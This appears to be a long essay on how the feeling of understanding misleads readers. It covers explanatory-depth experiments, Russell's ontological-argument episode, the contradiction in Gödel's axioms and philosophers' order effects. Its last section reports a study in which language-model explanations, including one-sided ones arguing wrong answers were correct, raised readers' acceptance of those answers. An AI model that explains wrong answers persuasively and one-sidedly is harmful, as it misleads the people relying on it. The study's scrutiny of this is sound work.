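In those experiments, people only had to say how they felt about an explanation. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to produce one. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They then tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

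A participant might rate her understanding of zippers a 5 because she has used them all her life and knows they have two rows of teeth and a slider. To write an explanation, she has to say how the slider makes the teeth interlock and why they stay locked when pulled sideways. If she can't, she has a specific reason to lower her rating. Participants did rate their understanding lower after writing explanations. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

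Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (the plots of films) or procedures (how to cook pasta). General overconfidence alone therefore doesn't explain the result. Checking whether one knows a fact is nearly the same as recalling it. A person who wonders whether she knows the capital of Slovenia either thinks of Ljubljana or doesn't. With a mechanism, she can recall a good deal, including what the thing looks like and what it is for, without recalling how it works.

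*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate something with knowing how its parts produce what it does. Ordinary language makes the two easy to confuse, because "How does this work?" can ask for either. Someone who asks it while trying to pair a phone with a speaker wants to know which button to press, not to hear about radio waves.

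An argument doesn't clearly belong to any one of these kinds. Someone who has read a philosophical argument can usually retell it like the plot of a film, from the premises to the surprising conclusion, and the experiments suggest that people judge fairly accurately how well they know a plot. But knowing why each step follows from the last seems more like knowing how a zipper works. A reader who can retell the argument may take this as a sign that she also knows why it works, just as people who can use a zipper think they can explain it.

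Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, later found the illusion in children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade. Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, found that more educated people accurately judged their understanding of topics that were merely familiar, but overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own college major. This may be because they remember having once understood the material. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* mentions that the illusion also likely arises because people feel they know what they could easily look up or ask an AI system.

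Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman applied the method to political policies, in a study whose summary Kling quotes in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. People who had to explain in detail how a policy would work came to think they understood it less well, and their views became more moderate. Neither happened when people listed their reasons for supporting or opposing the policy. Readers of philosophy normally give reasons when someone asks whether they understand an argument. The study suggests that a reader can list reasons for thinking that nobody is responsible for anything and feel just as sure afterwards that she understands the issue.

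### What explaining tests and what it misses

Trying to explain an argument is a better test of it than the feeling that it works, because an explanation can fail at a particular step, while the feeling is a response to the whole argument. The quality of the author's prose helps a reader less when she tries to write down why the third step follows from the second. If she can't, she also knows which step to check.

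People can explain false theories well. Eighteenth-century chemists could explain why a candle goes out under a glass by saying that burning releases a substance called phlogiston and that the air in the glass can hold only so much of it. Each step follows from the last, but phlogiston does not exist, and no amount of practice in explaining the theory would have shown this. Explaining an argument tests whether the reader understands it, not whether it is sound. A reader who succeeds may come away more confident in a false premise.

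In the invented example of the 100 arguments, 80 felt right after authors had polished the unsound ones, but only 16 of those 80 were sound. Suppose a reader tries to explain all 80 and succeeds with the 16 sound ones. Suppose also that 16 of the 64 unsound arguments have a missing step, which she discovers when she tries to explain them, and the other 48 have a false premise, which she doesn't notice. She still accepts 64 arguments, of which 16 are sound, so the proportion of sound arguments rises from 20% to 25%. Explaining would help far more in a subject where most faults are missing steps.

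Readers can also fail to explain a good argument. A zipper works even if its owner doesn't know how, and a student who can't reconstruct a proof in logic may simply not understand it well, so her failure is only weak evidence that the proof is flawed.

### Trout, Grimm and de Regt

According to Nguyen, Trout argues that we should largely ignore the sense of understanding because cognitive biases and other psychological influences easily corrupt it. Trout also considers the feeling superfluous at best, since scientists have much more accurate ways to recognise a good explanation, chiefly making predictions and testing them.

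The neuroscience experiments support Trout's first step. An irrelevant sentence changed how satisfied people were, and for some of them it mattered as much as whether there was an explanation at all. But satisfaction was still somewhat related to quality, since every group preferred good explanations on average. A scientist who can test a prediction loses almost nothing by ignoring a cue with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, or even 2.7, but a reader with no prediction to test would lose a little information that Trout's argument doesn't replace.

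Linda Zagzebski has claimed that we always know when we understand. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth, participants thought they understood things that they didn't. This is compatible with Zagzebski's claim if it means only that whenever people do understand something, they know it. The feeling of understanding would then accompany all real understanding, which would put the top of the likelihood ratio at 100%. The experiments concern the bottom, which is how often people have the feeling when they don't understand, and there the feeling is common too. To be useful to a reader, the claim would also have to mean that we know when we don't understand, and that is false.

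Stephen Grimm agrees with Trout on this point, according to Nguyen. Grimm and Henk de Regt also hold that being able to apply one's understanding in practice is part of understanding. (Michael Strevens thinks this skill typically follows from understanding but isn't part of it.) Grimm and de Regt's view suggests a way to defend the feeling of understanding. If understanding is partly a skill, then people who have just used the skill have some direct experience of whether they have it, as a pianist knows after playing a piece whether she can play it.

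Rozenblit and Keil's results fit this defence better than one might expect. In the second rating, people again reported how well they felt they understood, on the same scale as before, and their ratings fell because they had since tried to explain something. So the experiments show that the sense of understanding is unreliable before people have done anything with what they think they understand, but it may still be a decent guide afterwards.

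Readers in the neuroscience experiments rated the explanations without first using them. The circular ones might have lost their appeal if readers had tried to apply them to a new case. If people overestimate what others know because they find it hard to take another point of view, then helping them imagine someone who has never been to Connecticut should reduce the error. The circular explanation, that people make more mistakes about others' knowledge than about their own, gives no reason to expect this, even with a sentence about the frontal lobe added.

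This kind of test also works in philosophy, even though philosophical theories make few predictions. A reader can easily explain the premise that nobody is responsible for what they could not have avoided, and it may keep seeming true as long as she does nothing more than explain it. John Locke described a man who wakes in a room with someone he is glad to see and stays willingly, not knowing that the door is locked. The premise implies that he isn't responsible for staying, because he couldn't have left, and many people find that answer wrong. They are still relying on how the case strikes them, so this isn't like a failed prediction, but it is a second judgment that the argument's author didn't arrange for them to have.

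Scientists seem to need such tests too. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that the overestimates of understanding Keil and colleagues found in ordinary people probably affect scientific thinking as well. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends exposing them by registering predictions before collecting data and by writing theories as formal models. Philosophers already do the second when they put an argument into symbols. Perhaps the closest they could come to registering predictions is to write down, before defending a premise, what kind of case would make them give it up.

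### Why clarity ends inquiry

Nguyen is concerned less with scientists than with people who have to make decisions soon. In his 2022 lecture *Hostile Epistemology*, he lists things relevant to his own life that he had just failed to look into, including whether his children's new vitamins were reliable and whether his university's grading spreadsheet still added up correctly. Nobody can investigate everything that matters to them, or find out what is worth investigating by investigating everything first. People therefore need a quick signal of when to stop, and Nguyen thinks clarity serves as that signal.

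He borrows the philosopher Justin Dallmann's comparison of people's open questions to a queue ordered by priority. A sense of clarity moves a question to the back without closing it. A reader could in principle return to an argument that seemed clear, but in practice something more confusing is always ahead of it.

The feeling of understanding is a useful signal only if it comes sooner than the full investigation it stands in for, so it can differ from what that investigation would find. An author can exploit this by imitating the experience of understanding. A system of ideas can let people move easily between its parts, sort new cases and come up with explanations without being accurate. It doesn't even need to withstand scrutiny, as long as people feel they have understood it before they examine it closely. Nguyen compares this to a Potemkin village, which needs only house fronts if they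 persuade visitors not to try the doors.

Nguyen's first example is a certain kind of conspiracy theory. Drawing on Jamieson and Cappella's study of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, he describes a worldview in which two sides are at war and anyone who disagrees belongs to the wrong one. Disagreement between apparently sincere people is ordinarily quite hard to explain, but it becomes easy once a listener accepts this worldview. A flat-Earth believer he quotes from a CNN interview said that the universe now felt "more manageable". These people would pass Rozenblit and Keil's test, at least in their own eyes, because they can explain one event after another and every step leads to the next.

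Objections can also make such theories more convincing. If the host has predicted that the press will accuse him of lying, an accusation looks like a successful prediction. Nguyen, following Endre Begby, says that this gives listeners a reason to trust the host more, and adds that explaining the accusation away so easily produces a further sense of clarity. The first claim is too generous. Suppose that a hostile press would accuse a truthful host 90% of the time, and that an ordinary press would accuse an untruthful one 90% of the time. The accusation is then equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it gives listeners a sense of clarity but no reason to trust the host more.

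Philosophical arguments sometimes have the same feature. Suppose someone objects to the view that free will is an illusion by saying that she plainly does make free choices. A defender of the view can reply that this is exactly how the illusion would seem to her. The reply may be correct, but she would have made the same objection if she were free, so her objection doesn't support the view, however neatly the view explains it.

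Nguyen's other example involves no deceiver. A university where he once worked required departments to record their students' results under official learning outcomes. Scores on a multiple-choice test counted towards "Critical Thinking", which counted towards the department's outcomes, which supported the university's core values. Anyone entering the scores could see how everything connected and produce justifications that colleagues would accept at once. Nothing in the system prompted anyone to ask whether the test measured critical thinking. People fluent in the official terms also seemed more competent than those who tried to describe in other words what their students had learned.

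A shared philosophical vocabulary can satisfy the people who use it without informing them. Somebody who has learned to sort every view about responsibility into "compatibilist" and "incompatibilist" can place a new paper in seconds and talk easily with others who do the same. This is a real ability, but they could classify the positions just as well if all of them were mistaken.

These cases are only indirect evidence that clarity stops people inquiring, because people have other reasons to go along with these belief systems. Limbaugh's listeners may have enjoyed being on the right side, and university staff use official terms because the administration requires it. The study by Fernbach and colleagues fits the claim, since people held more moderate views after losing some of their sense of understanding, but it didn't measure whether they inquired further.

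### Becoming suspicious of clarity

To counter the habit of ending an inquiry once an idea feels satisfying, Nguyen mainly recommends learning a second habit. People have learned to be wary of food that is a little too delicious, because they know manufacturers design it to be so. Nguyen suggests that readers should similarly learn to notice ideas that are effortless, pleasant and explain everything, and respond by investigating them more.

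Nguyen's advice to check clear arguments more is better than advice to trust them less, because Schwarz found that people who discount a feeling tend to discount it too far. A sound argument will pass the extra checks. The advice also puts the checking where it can prevent mistakes, since a reader is unlikely to accept an argument that feels wrong to her, and the bad arguments that can mislead her are therefore among those that feel right. This holds whether the likelihood ratio is 2 or 1.

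Checking arguments that seem very clear takes time, which people were already short of. A reader who has to look further into both confusing and very clear arguments can skip only the moderately clear ones. Nguyen doesn't say how clear is too clear. Good mathematical proofs are often effortless to follow once one has seen them, and rechecking every one would waste a great deal of effort.

Authors can adapt as well. Nguyen admits this in his lecture, with an example about buying spirits. Because companies run by marketing people spend their money on attractive labels, he began to avoid bottles with good graphic design. The rule worked fairly well, but for years it kept him from a very good local rye whose maker had an artist in the family. If enough customers followed the rule, marketers would start designing plain labels, and he suspects they already do. He compares replacing one shortcut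 with another to moving a shield, which always exposes some other part of the body. An author who knows that readers distrust smooth prose can include a few rough sentences and an admission that the matter is complicated.

It is also unclear how a reader would learn to recognise excessive clarity by feel. People learn that delicious food can be unhealthy when they gain weight or see a doctor. Unkelbach taught participants to distrust easy-to-read statements by having them practise on statements they already knew to be true or false. Moral reasoning provides no such feedback, which is why Nguyen thinks it would make a good target for manipulators. Someone who practises only on conspiracy theories she already rejects may learn to distrust her opponents' arguments rather than excessive clarity.

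Nguyen also recommends spending more time with openly unfinished ways of talking, such as metaphor. Following Elisabeth Camp, he argues that metaphors suit subjects people don't yet understand, because a metaphor gives only a rough idea of something and makes it obvious that there is more to find out. Someone who says that Robert's neurosis is a lot like Liza's is admitting that they can't yet say what the two have in common. The recommendation is attractive, but vagueness can impress readers too. Väth and colleagues cite research in which people mistook vague statements for profound ones, and a reader who finds a metaphor deep has no more reason to keep investigating than one who finds a diagram clear.

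Suspicion of ideas that explain everything seems the easiest part of Nguyen's advice to use, because it doesn't depend on recognising a feeling. A reader can ask what the author would have said if the facts had been the other way round. If the same account would have explained those facts just as smoothly, its success with the actual facts is no evidence for it. This test catches only some bad arguments, because a theory can rule out many things and still be false, as the phlogiston theory was.

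## The ontological argument, felt and checked

The ontological argument is an attempt to prove that God exists from what the word "God" means, without evidence about the world. Anselm of Canterbury put it forward in 1078, and philosophers still disagree about it. It is a useful case study because Bertrand Russell described suddenly feeling sure it was right, then later rejected it, and because logicians have since checked a modern version by computer.

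Anselm's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. "God" means a being so great that nobody can conceive of a greater one.
2. Anyone who understands this definition has such a being in mind.
3. Suppose that the being exists only in people's minds.
4. A being that also exists in reality is greater than one that is otherwise the same but exists only in the mind.
5. We can conceive of the being existing in reality, so we can conceive of something greater than it.
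6. The definition rules this out, so the supposition in step 3 is false, and the being exists in reality.

Anselm's contemporary Gaunilo objected that the same steps, with "island" in place of "being", would prove that a perfect island exists. If that is absurd, and islands don't differ from God in a relevant way, one of the steps must be faulty, but the objection doesn't show which. Even if every step is sound, the argument proves less than it seems to. Rushby remarks in *Computational Metaphysics* that why this greatest thing should be the Christian God is a separate question, and that the greatest thing seems more like Spinoza's "God or Nature".

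### Russell and the tin of tobacco

In 1894 Russell was a student at Cambridge, reading the British followers of Hegel. He particularly admired F. H. Bradley, who held that reality is a single perfect whole, the Absolute, and that we distort any part we consider separately. Russell's teacher G. F. Stout persuaded him that this philosophy depended on the ontological argument. *Great God in boots!* (Spadoni, 1976) reprints a 1911 letter in which Russell described what happened next. A week before his last exam, he ran out of tobacco while working and went out to buy a tin. On the way back he suddenly seemed to see truth in the argument, threw the tin into the air and exclaimed, "Great God in boots, the ontological argument is sound".

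Russell had stopped believing in God at eighteen, and nothing suggests that he started again. According to Spadoni, he accepted the argument as a proof of the Absolute. Russell gave the reasoning in an essay he wrote that May. Whenever we make a judgment, we assert something about reality. This is true even of denials, since we can deny that a wall is white only because it has some other colour. But if we deny reality as a whole, we have nothing to base the denial on. So we have to think of the Absolute as existing, unless we give up making judgments altogether.

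At most, this shows that people who make judgments have to suppose that something is real, not that the supposition is true or that what is real forms a single perfect whole. Russell could set out the reasoning in an essay, so he evidently didn't notice either gap when he tried to explain it.

Russell still relied on the argument in a paper he presented in February 1897. According to his letter, he remained a Hegelian for three or four years, until his friend G. E. Moore led him to abandon Hegel. He mentions no fault in the argument there, so he may simply have dropped it along with the philosophy it supported. In "On Denoting" (1905), he explained what was wrong with the version that runs "the most perfect being has every perfection, existence is a perfection, so the most perfect being exists". On his analysis, a statement about "the most perfect being" already says that there is exactly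 one such being, so the first premise assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

Forty years later, in *A History of Western Philosophy*, Russell remarked that it is easier to feel sure the argument is fallacious than to work out where the fallacy is. He had known the feeling that the argument works and also recognised the feeling that it doesn't, but neither feeling identifies a particular step. The argument is harder to check than the puzzles in the experiments, where people who had false insights could look at the letters again.

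This is one man's recollection, seventeen years later, of an argument that wasn't quite Anselm's. In a later account, quoted in *The Ontological Argument*, Russell writes that he saw "in a flash (or thought I saw)" that the argument was valid, although he remembers shouting that it was sound. Apparently he couldn't tell validity from soundness by what he felt in Trinity Lane.

### Gödel's axioms

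The logician Kurt Gödel worked on the argument for decades and left a manuscript of it dated 1970. He replaced Anselm's idea of greatness with that of a positive property, and gave rules for it but didn't define it. The table follows Benzmüller and Scott (2025), *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*. P(φ) means that the property φ is positive, ¬φ is the property of lacking φ, □ means "necessarily", ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

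| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | If two properties are positive, so is having both. | P(φ) ∧ P(ψ) → P(φ ∧ ψ) |
| Axiom 2a | Either a property or its negation is positive, never both. | P(φ) ⊻ P(¬φ) |
| God-like | A God-like thing has every positive property. | G(x) ≡ ∀φ[P(φ) → φ(x)] |
| Essence | An essence of x necessarily implies every property that x has. | φ Ess x ≡ ∀ψ[ψ(x) → □∀y(φ(y) → ψ(y))] |
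| Axiom 2b | A positive property is necessarily positive. | P(φ) → □P(φ) |
| Necessary existence | For each essence of x, there is necessarily something that has it. | E(x) ≡ ∀φ[φ Ess x → □∃y φ(y)] |
| Axiom 3 | Necessary existence is positive. | P(E) |
| Axiom 4 | Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is positive. | P(φ) ∧ □∀y(φ(y) → ψ(y)) → P(ψ) |

Gödel first needs to show that there could be a God-like thing. Suppose that φ is positive but nothing could have it. Then "everything that has φ lacks φ" is true, because there are no exceptions. Axiom 4 makes lacking φ positive as well, and Axiom 2a forbids that. So for any positive property, there could be something that has it. Being God-like is positive, provided that Axiom 1 covers any number of properties, as Gödel says in a footnote. Hence there could be a God-like thing.

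He then argues that if there is a God-like thing, there has to be one. Every property of a God-like thing is positive, since otherwise its negation would be positive and the thing would have the negation instead. By Axiom 2b these properties are necessarily positive, so anything God-like must have all of them, which makes being God-like an essence of any God-like thing. A God-like thing also has necessary existence, because that is positive, so something must have its essence. Since that essence is being God-like, there must be a God-like thing.

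Gödel joins the two parts with a principle from modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. The principle is that whatever could be necessary is true. A God-like thing could exist, so it could be necessary that one exists. Therefore one does exist, and it exists necessarily.

### The contradiction

Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016) that Leo-II, a program that searches for formal proofs, derived a contradiction from these axioms in 2013. They needed a long time to understand the derivation, although its main idea turned out to be simple. They also rebuilt it in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof that a person writes.

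Gödel's definition of essence doesn't require that x actually have the property φ. Take a property that nothing could have, such as being a married bachelor. Since there can be no married bachelors, it is true without exception that all of them are philosophers, that all of them are snub-nosed, and so on for any property at all. Being a married bachelor therefore necessarily implies everything that is true of Socrates, which makes it an essence of Socrates. By the same reasoning, it is an essence of everything else. The contradiction follows in four steps:

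1. If a thing had necessary existence, there would have to be something with each of its essences, including a married bachelor. There can't be, so nothing can have necessary existence.
2. A property that nothing can have necessarily implies every property. Necessary existence therefore implies being a married bachelor, and also implies not being one.
3. Necessary existence is positive by Axiom 3, so both of these are positive by Axiom 4.
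4. By Axiom 2a, they can't both be positive.

The logician Dana Scott's variant of the argument adds the condition that an essence of x must be a property x has. In symbols, the definition begins "φ Ess x ≡ φ(x) ∧ …" and continues as before. Socrates isn't a married bachelor, so being one is no longer one of his essences, and the first step fails.

The axioms of Gödel's 1970 argument contradict each other, so they can't all be true, and the argument is unsound whatever one believes about God. It is still valid, because anything follows from contradictory premises, including that there is no God. A reader who felt that every step of the proof followed could have been right about every step and still missed the contradiction, because no step deals with whether a property that nothing can have might be an essence.

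### What earlier readers had noticed

Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo slightly overstate the case when they say that the inconsistency went unnoticed until 2013. Benzmüller and Scott point out that the philosopher Robert Adams had already seen that a property necessarily false of everything would be an essence of everything, and that undesirable conclusions followed. But he didn't say that the axioms were inconsistent.

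Scott hadn't seen the contradiction. Gödel showed him brief notes on the argument in 1970, and Scott included the extra condition because he found it natural. Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel Paleo describe his reason as cosmetic in *Computer-Assisted Analysis of the Anderson-Hájek Ontological Controversy*. Scott then discussed his version in a seminar without Gödel's permission, and word of the proof spread from there. Some of its early readers therefore saw a consistent set of axioms.

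The condition also appears in earlier notes among Gödel's papers. *The Development of Gödel's Ontological Proof* (Kanckos and Lethen, 2019) transcribes three versions of the argument from those notes. We don't know whether he meant to leave the condition out in 1970. Readers of the manuscript probably missed the omission because they took for granted that a thing has its own essence, whereas Leo-II processed only the formula.

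### What the computer can and cannot settle

Computers have also checked the repaired argument. A program searching for examples found a situation in which all the repaired axioms are true, with one possible world containing one thing, which is God-like. This proves the axioms are consistent, because contradictory axioms can't all be true. But it is little evidence that they are true in a world with more than one thing.

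Isabelle confirmed that the conclusion follows from the repaired axioms if Axiom 1 covers any number of properties. With only the two-property version, the provers couldn't show that a God-like thing is possible. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, transferred the whole study to a second proof assistant and proved every named result again, which makes it less likely that the results come from a software fault. Six automated provers also attempted the study's 294 theorems and 45 statements that the study had refuted or left open. Together they proved 232 of the theorems, each within a minute, and none of the 45 other statements.

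The provers also derived modal collapse, the consequence that everything true is necessarily true. Suppose it rained in Bamberg this morning. The God-like thing then has the property of existing while it is true that it rained there this morning. Being God-like is its essence and necessarily implies all its properties, so anything God-like in any possible world has this property too. Every possible world contains something God-like, so it rained in Bamberg this morning in every possible world.

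If modal collapse holds, nobody could ever have done anything other than what they did. Many readers would conclude that one of the axioms must be false. Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel probably welcomed the result. A computer can show that the axioms lead to modal collapse, but people have to decide whether to accept the collapse or reject an axiom.

They also have to judge the axioms directly. Axiom 2a requires that either being left-handed or not being left-handed is positive, and it isn't obvious why either should be. In *A patch to the possibility part of Gödel's Ontological Proof*, Gustafsson (2020) argues that Gödel's proof that positive properties are possible relies on implausible assumptions about value, and offers a different proof of the same claim. Gödel's ontological proof also depends surprisingly little on what "positive" means. Someone who adopts the same rules for negative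 properties can prove that an evil being necessarily exists, though Benzmüller and Scott point out that this being has exactly the same properties as Gödel's God-like being.

Benzmüller and Scott removed the contradiction in a second way, by keeping Gödel's definition of essence and changing "necessarily implies" so that a property nothing has can't imply anything. Both repairs give consistent axioms from which the conclusion follows, so formal checks can't determine which is closer to what Gödel meant. That takes historical evidence, and his earlier notes support the first repair.

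### Order effects in professional philosophers

Trained philosophers may not make such judgments reliably. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012) found that the order in which philosophers read moral cases affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2015) reports a larger study of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. It describes three cases in which someone kills one person to save five from a runaway boxcar. In Switch, he diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. In Push, he pushes a hiker in front of it, and in Drop, he pulls a lever that drops someone in front of it.

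Each participant rated Switch and one of the other cases on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The table shows how many gave both cases the same rating. The last two rows combine the two pairs of cases.

| Participants and cases | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
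| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

Most of the change was in ratings of Switch, which averaged 3.2 when people read it first and 4.2 when they had just judged one of the other cases. This comparison included only 99 ethics specialists, so their apparently larger order effect may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that specialising in ethics made the effect smaller. Philosophers who said they already had stable opinions on these problems showed the effect too. Half of the participants had to wait fifteen seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, and order affected them just as much.

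The wording of a case also affected philosophers' choices. In one case, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and another has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when they read how many people would die, compared with 32% when they read how many would be saved. Among the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%.

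The evidence that order affects general principles is weaker. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who read Switch first endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. Of those who read the cases in the other order, 46% did. In the 2015 study, the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

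Order effects can be rational. Someone who has just condemned Push may notice that Switch resembles it and want her two answers to agree. But people who read Switch first could compare the same two cases, and more of them decided that the cases differed. The order might also affect whether Locke's man in the locked room persuades a reader to give up a premise about responsibility, and an author who presents several such cases usually chooses their order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied moral cases and say that judgments in other areas, such as philosophy of mind, need further research. It is therefore unclear how far their findings apply to axioms about positive properties.

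### Epistemic learned helplessness

A reader who can't find a fault in an argument, but doesn't trust her own judgment of its premises, could still decline to believe the conclusion. The blogger Scott Alexander defends this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, his name for the habit of not trying to evaluate certain arguments because one has learned that trying goes badly.

Alexander's main example is *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky rewrites ancient history. Alexander read it when he was young and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the replies to them. The cycle ended when he read other eccentric historians. Each seemed to have proved his theory, but Noah's Flood can't be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and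 decided to believe the professors.

He gives a Bayesian justification. If false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and hearing a convincing argument shouldn't change his mind. False theories of ancient history did often convince him, but they are a poor sample of false arguments in general because he was reading the most gifted writers of their kind. He also applies the policy himself only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

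A reader can decline to believe the conclusion even if the likelihood ratio is above 1. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that a God-like being exists, and an argument she can't fault has a likelihood ratio of 2. She should raise her estimate to just under 10% and still think the conclusion is probably false. Alexander goes further and says he won't admit even the slightest possibility that a convincing argument about the Bronze Age is right. That would be justified only if convincingness carried no information.

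People already treat some philosophical arguments this way. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which concludes that we may well be living in a computer simulation. He also says he has never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly. He thinks taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for most people nearly all the time, because it would let any sufficiently clever speaker talk them into anything.

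The policy protects false beliefs as well as true ones. Alexander admits that someone who grew up among astrologers and rejects whatever sounds strange to her will reject good arguments against astrology. He also concedes that only people without the habit can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. The policy therefore works only if some people don't follow it. It also needs experts to defer to. Archaeologists agree on a good deal about the Bronze Age, but philosophers have no comparable consensus on God or free will. Someone who defers to the ethicists in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study would be relying on judgments that depended on which case came first.

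The policy does less damage if it applies only to how convincing an argument sounds. A reader can refuse to believe that Gödel's axioms prove anything about God and still accept that they contradict each other, because she can check the four steps about the married bachelor herself. She has those steps because people took the argument seriously enough to translate it into a form a computer could search.

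## Language models' explanations of right and wrong answers

Readers who can't check an argument can ask a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to answer questions. The model usually explains its answer, but it can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. With exam problems, researchers can count how often an explanation leads people to accept a right answer and how often it leads them to accept a wrong one.

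### Exam problems that readers couldn't solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates online and showed each one eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problem. The model DeepSeek R1 had answered four of the problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

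There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's reasoning trace, the text the model generates before its final answer, which reads like someone thinking a problem through
- the answer with a short summary of that trace, which another model wrote
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which a third model, DeepSeek V3, argued that the answer was correct, even when it wasn't
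- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect

The last column of the table divides the first percentage by the second, which gives the likelihood ratio of accepting an answer.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
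| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 1.11 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 1.29 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 1.39 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 1.44 |

(Some figures differ slightly elsewhere in the paper. Its precision for the answer alone, 53.3%, would make the first ratio 1.14.)

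Even the best of these ratios is low. A reader who thinks an answer has a 20% chance of being right, and then accepts it after reading a two-sided explanation, should raise that chance to about 26.5%. The figure would be about 24% after a one-sided explanation and about 22% after seeing the answer alone.

Participants' rejections were slightly more informative than their acceptances. Those who read one-sided explanations rejected 26% of the right answers and 42% of the wrong ones, so a rejection should lower a 20% chance that the answer is right to about 13%. A rejection after a two-sided explanation should lower it by almost the same amount. Similarly, the students who judged syllogisms gave more informative verdicts when something was pushing them toward the opposite verdict.

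The researchers in this study selected the answers so that half were wrong. Suppose instead that a model gets 95% of such problems right, and that readers given two-sided explanations accept right and wrong answers as often as these participants did. They would judge 67% of the answers correctly, while someone who accepted every answer without reading would be right 95% of the time. When readers' judgment is this weak, the model's track record matters far more than their impression of its explanation, but no one can measure a model's track record on free will.

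### What the study does and doesn't support

Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with the answer alone. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that measure, false trust was highest with the answer alone (47.3%), followed by one-sided explanations (43.9%), summaries (43.6%), traces (41.9%) and two-sided explanations (40.9%). In a footnote, they attribute the 47.3% to participants' inability to tell right answers from wrong ones without an explanation. That is probably true, but it is a point in favour of explanations.

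One-sided explanations could lower false trust even while leading people to accept more wrong answers, because they raised acceptance of right answers by more. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, participants who saw only the answer would accept about 60 right ones and 54 wrong ones. Those with one-sided explanations would accept 74 right ones and 58 wrong ones. They would accept four more wrong answers, but wrong answers would make up a smaller share of all the answers they accepted.

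Palod and colleagues also write that, compared with showing the answer alone, only two-sided explanations led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones. But in their results, the summaries also increased acceptance of right answers, by 5.6 points, and rejection of wrong ones, by 3.2 points. Only one-sided explanations led people to accept more wrong answers.

The paper's significance tests compare each of the other groups with the two-sided group. Two of the twelve comparisons of accuracy and acceptance were significant. Participants who saw only the answer had lower odds of judging correctly (odds ratio 0.72, p = .032), and those who saw one-sided explanations had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer (odds ratio 1.73, p = .017). Neither result would remain significant after the usual correction for twelve comparisons. In a simpler analysis in the same paper,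 accuracy was 7.3 points higher with two-sided explanations than with the answer alone (95% interval −2.6 to 17.0).

None of the tests compares one-sided explanations with the answer alone, the comparison needed to show that an explanation misled people. Calculated from the percentages, the difference in acceptance is about 4 points for wrong answers, with an interval from roughly −10 to 18, and about 14 points for right answers, with an interval from 1 to 27. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every judgment as independent. The evidence that one-sided explanations increased acceptance is therefore stronger for right answers than for wrong ones.

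Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, two with right answers and two with wrong ones, so half of those judgments were about the same two mistakes. An unusually persuasive explanation for either wrong answer would have changed the result a lot. DeepSeek R1 is also an older model, and newer ones may explain their wrong answers better.

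### Feeling helped

After each judgment, participants who had seen some reasoning also said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for one-sided explanations, 72% for two-sided ones, 64% for summaries and 57% for traces. But DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided explanations and had no part in producing R1's answers, so those explanations couldn't show how R1 reached them. The participants' sense of understanding resembles the one people have about zippers before they try to explain how a zipper works.

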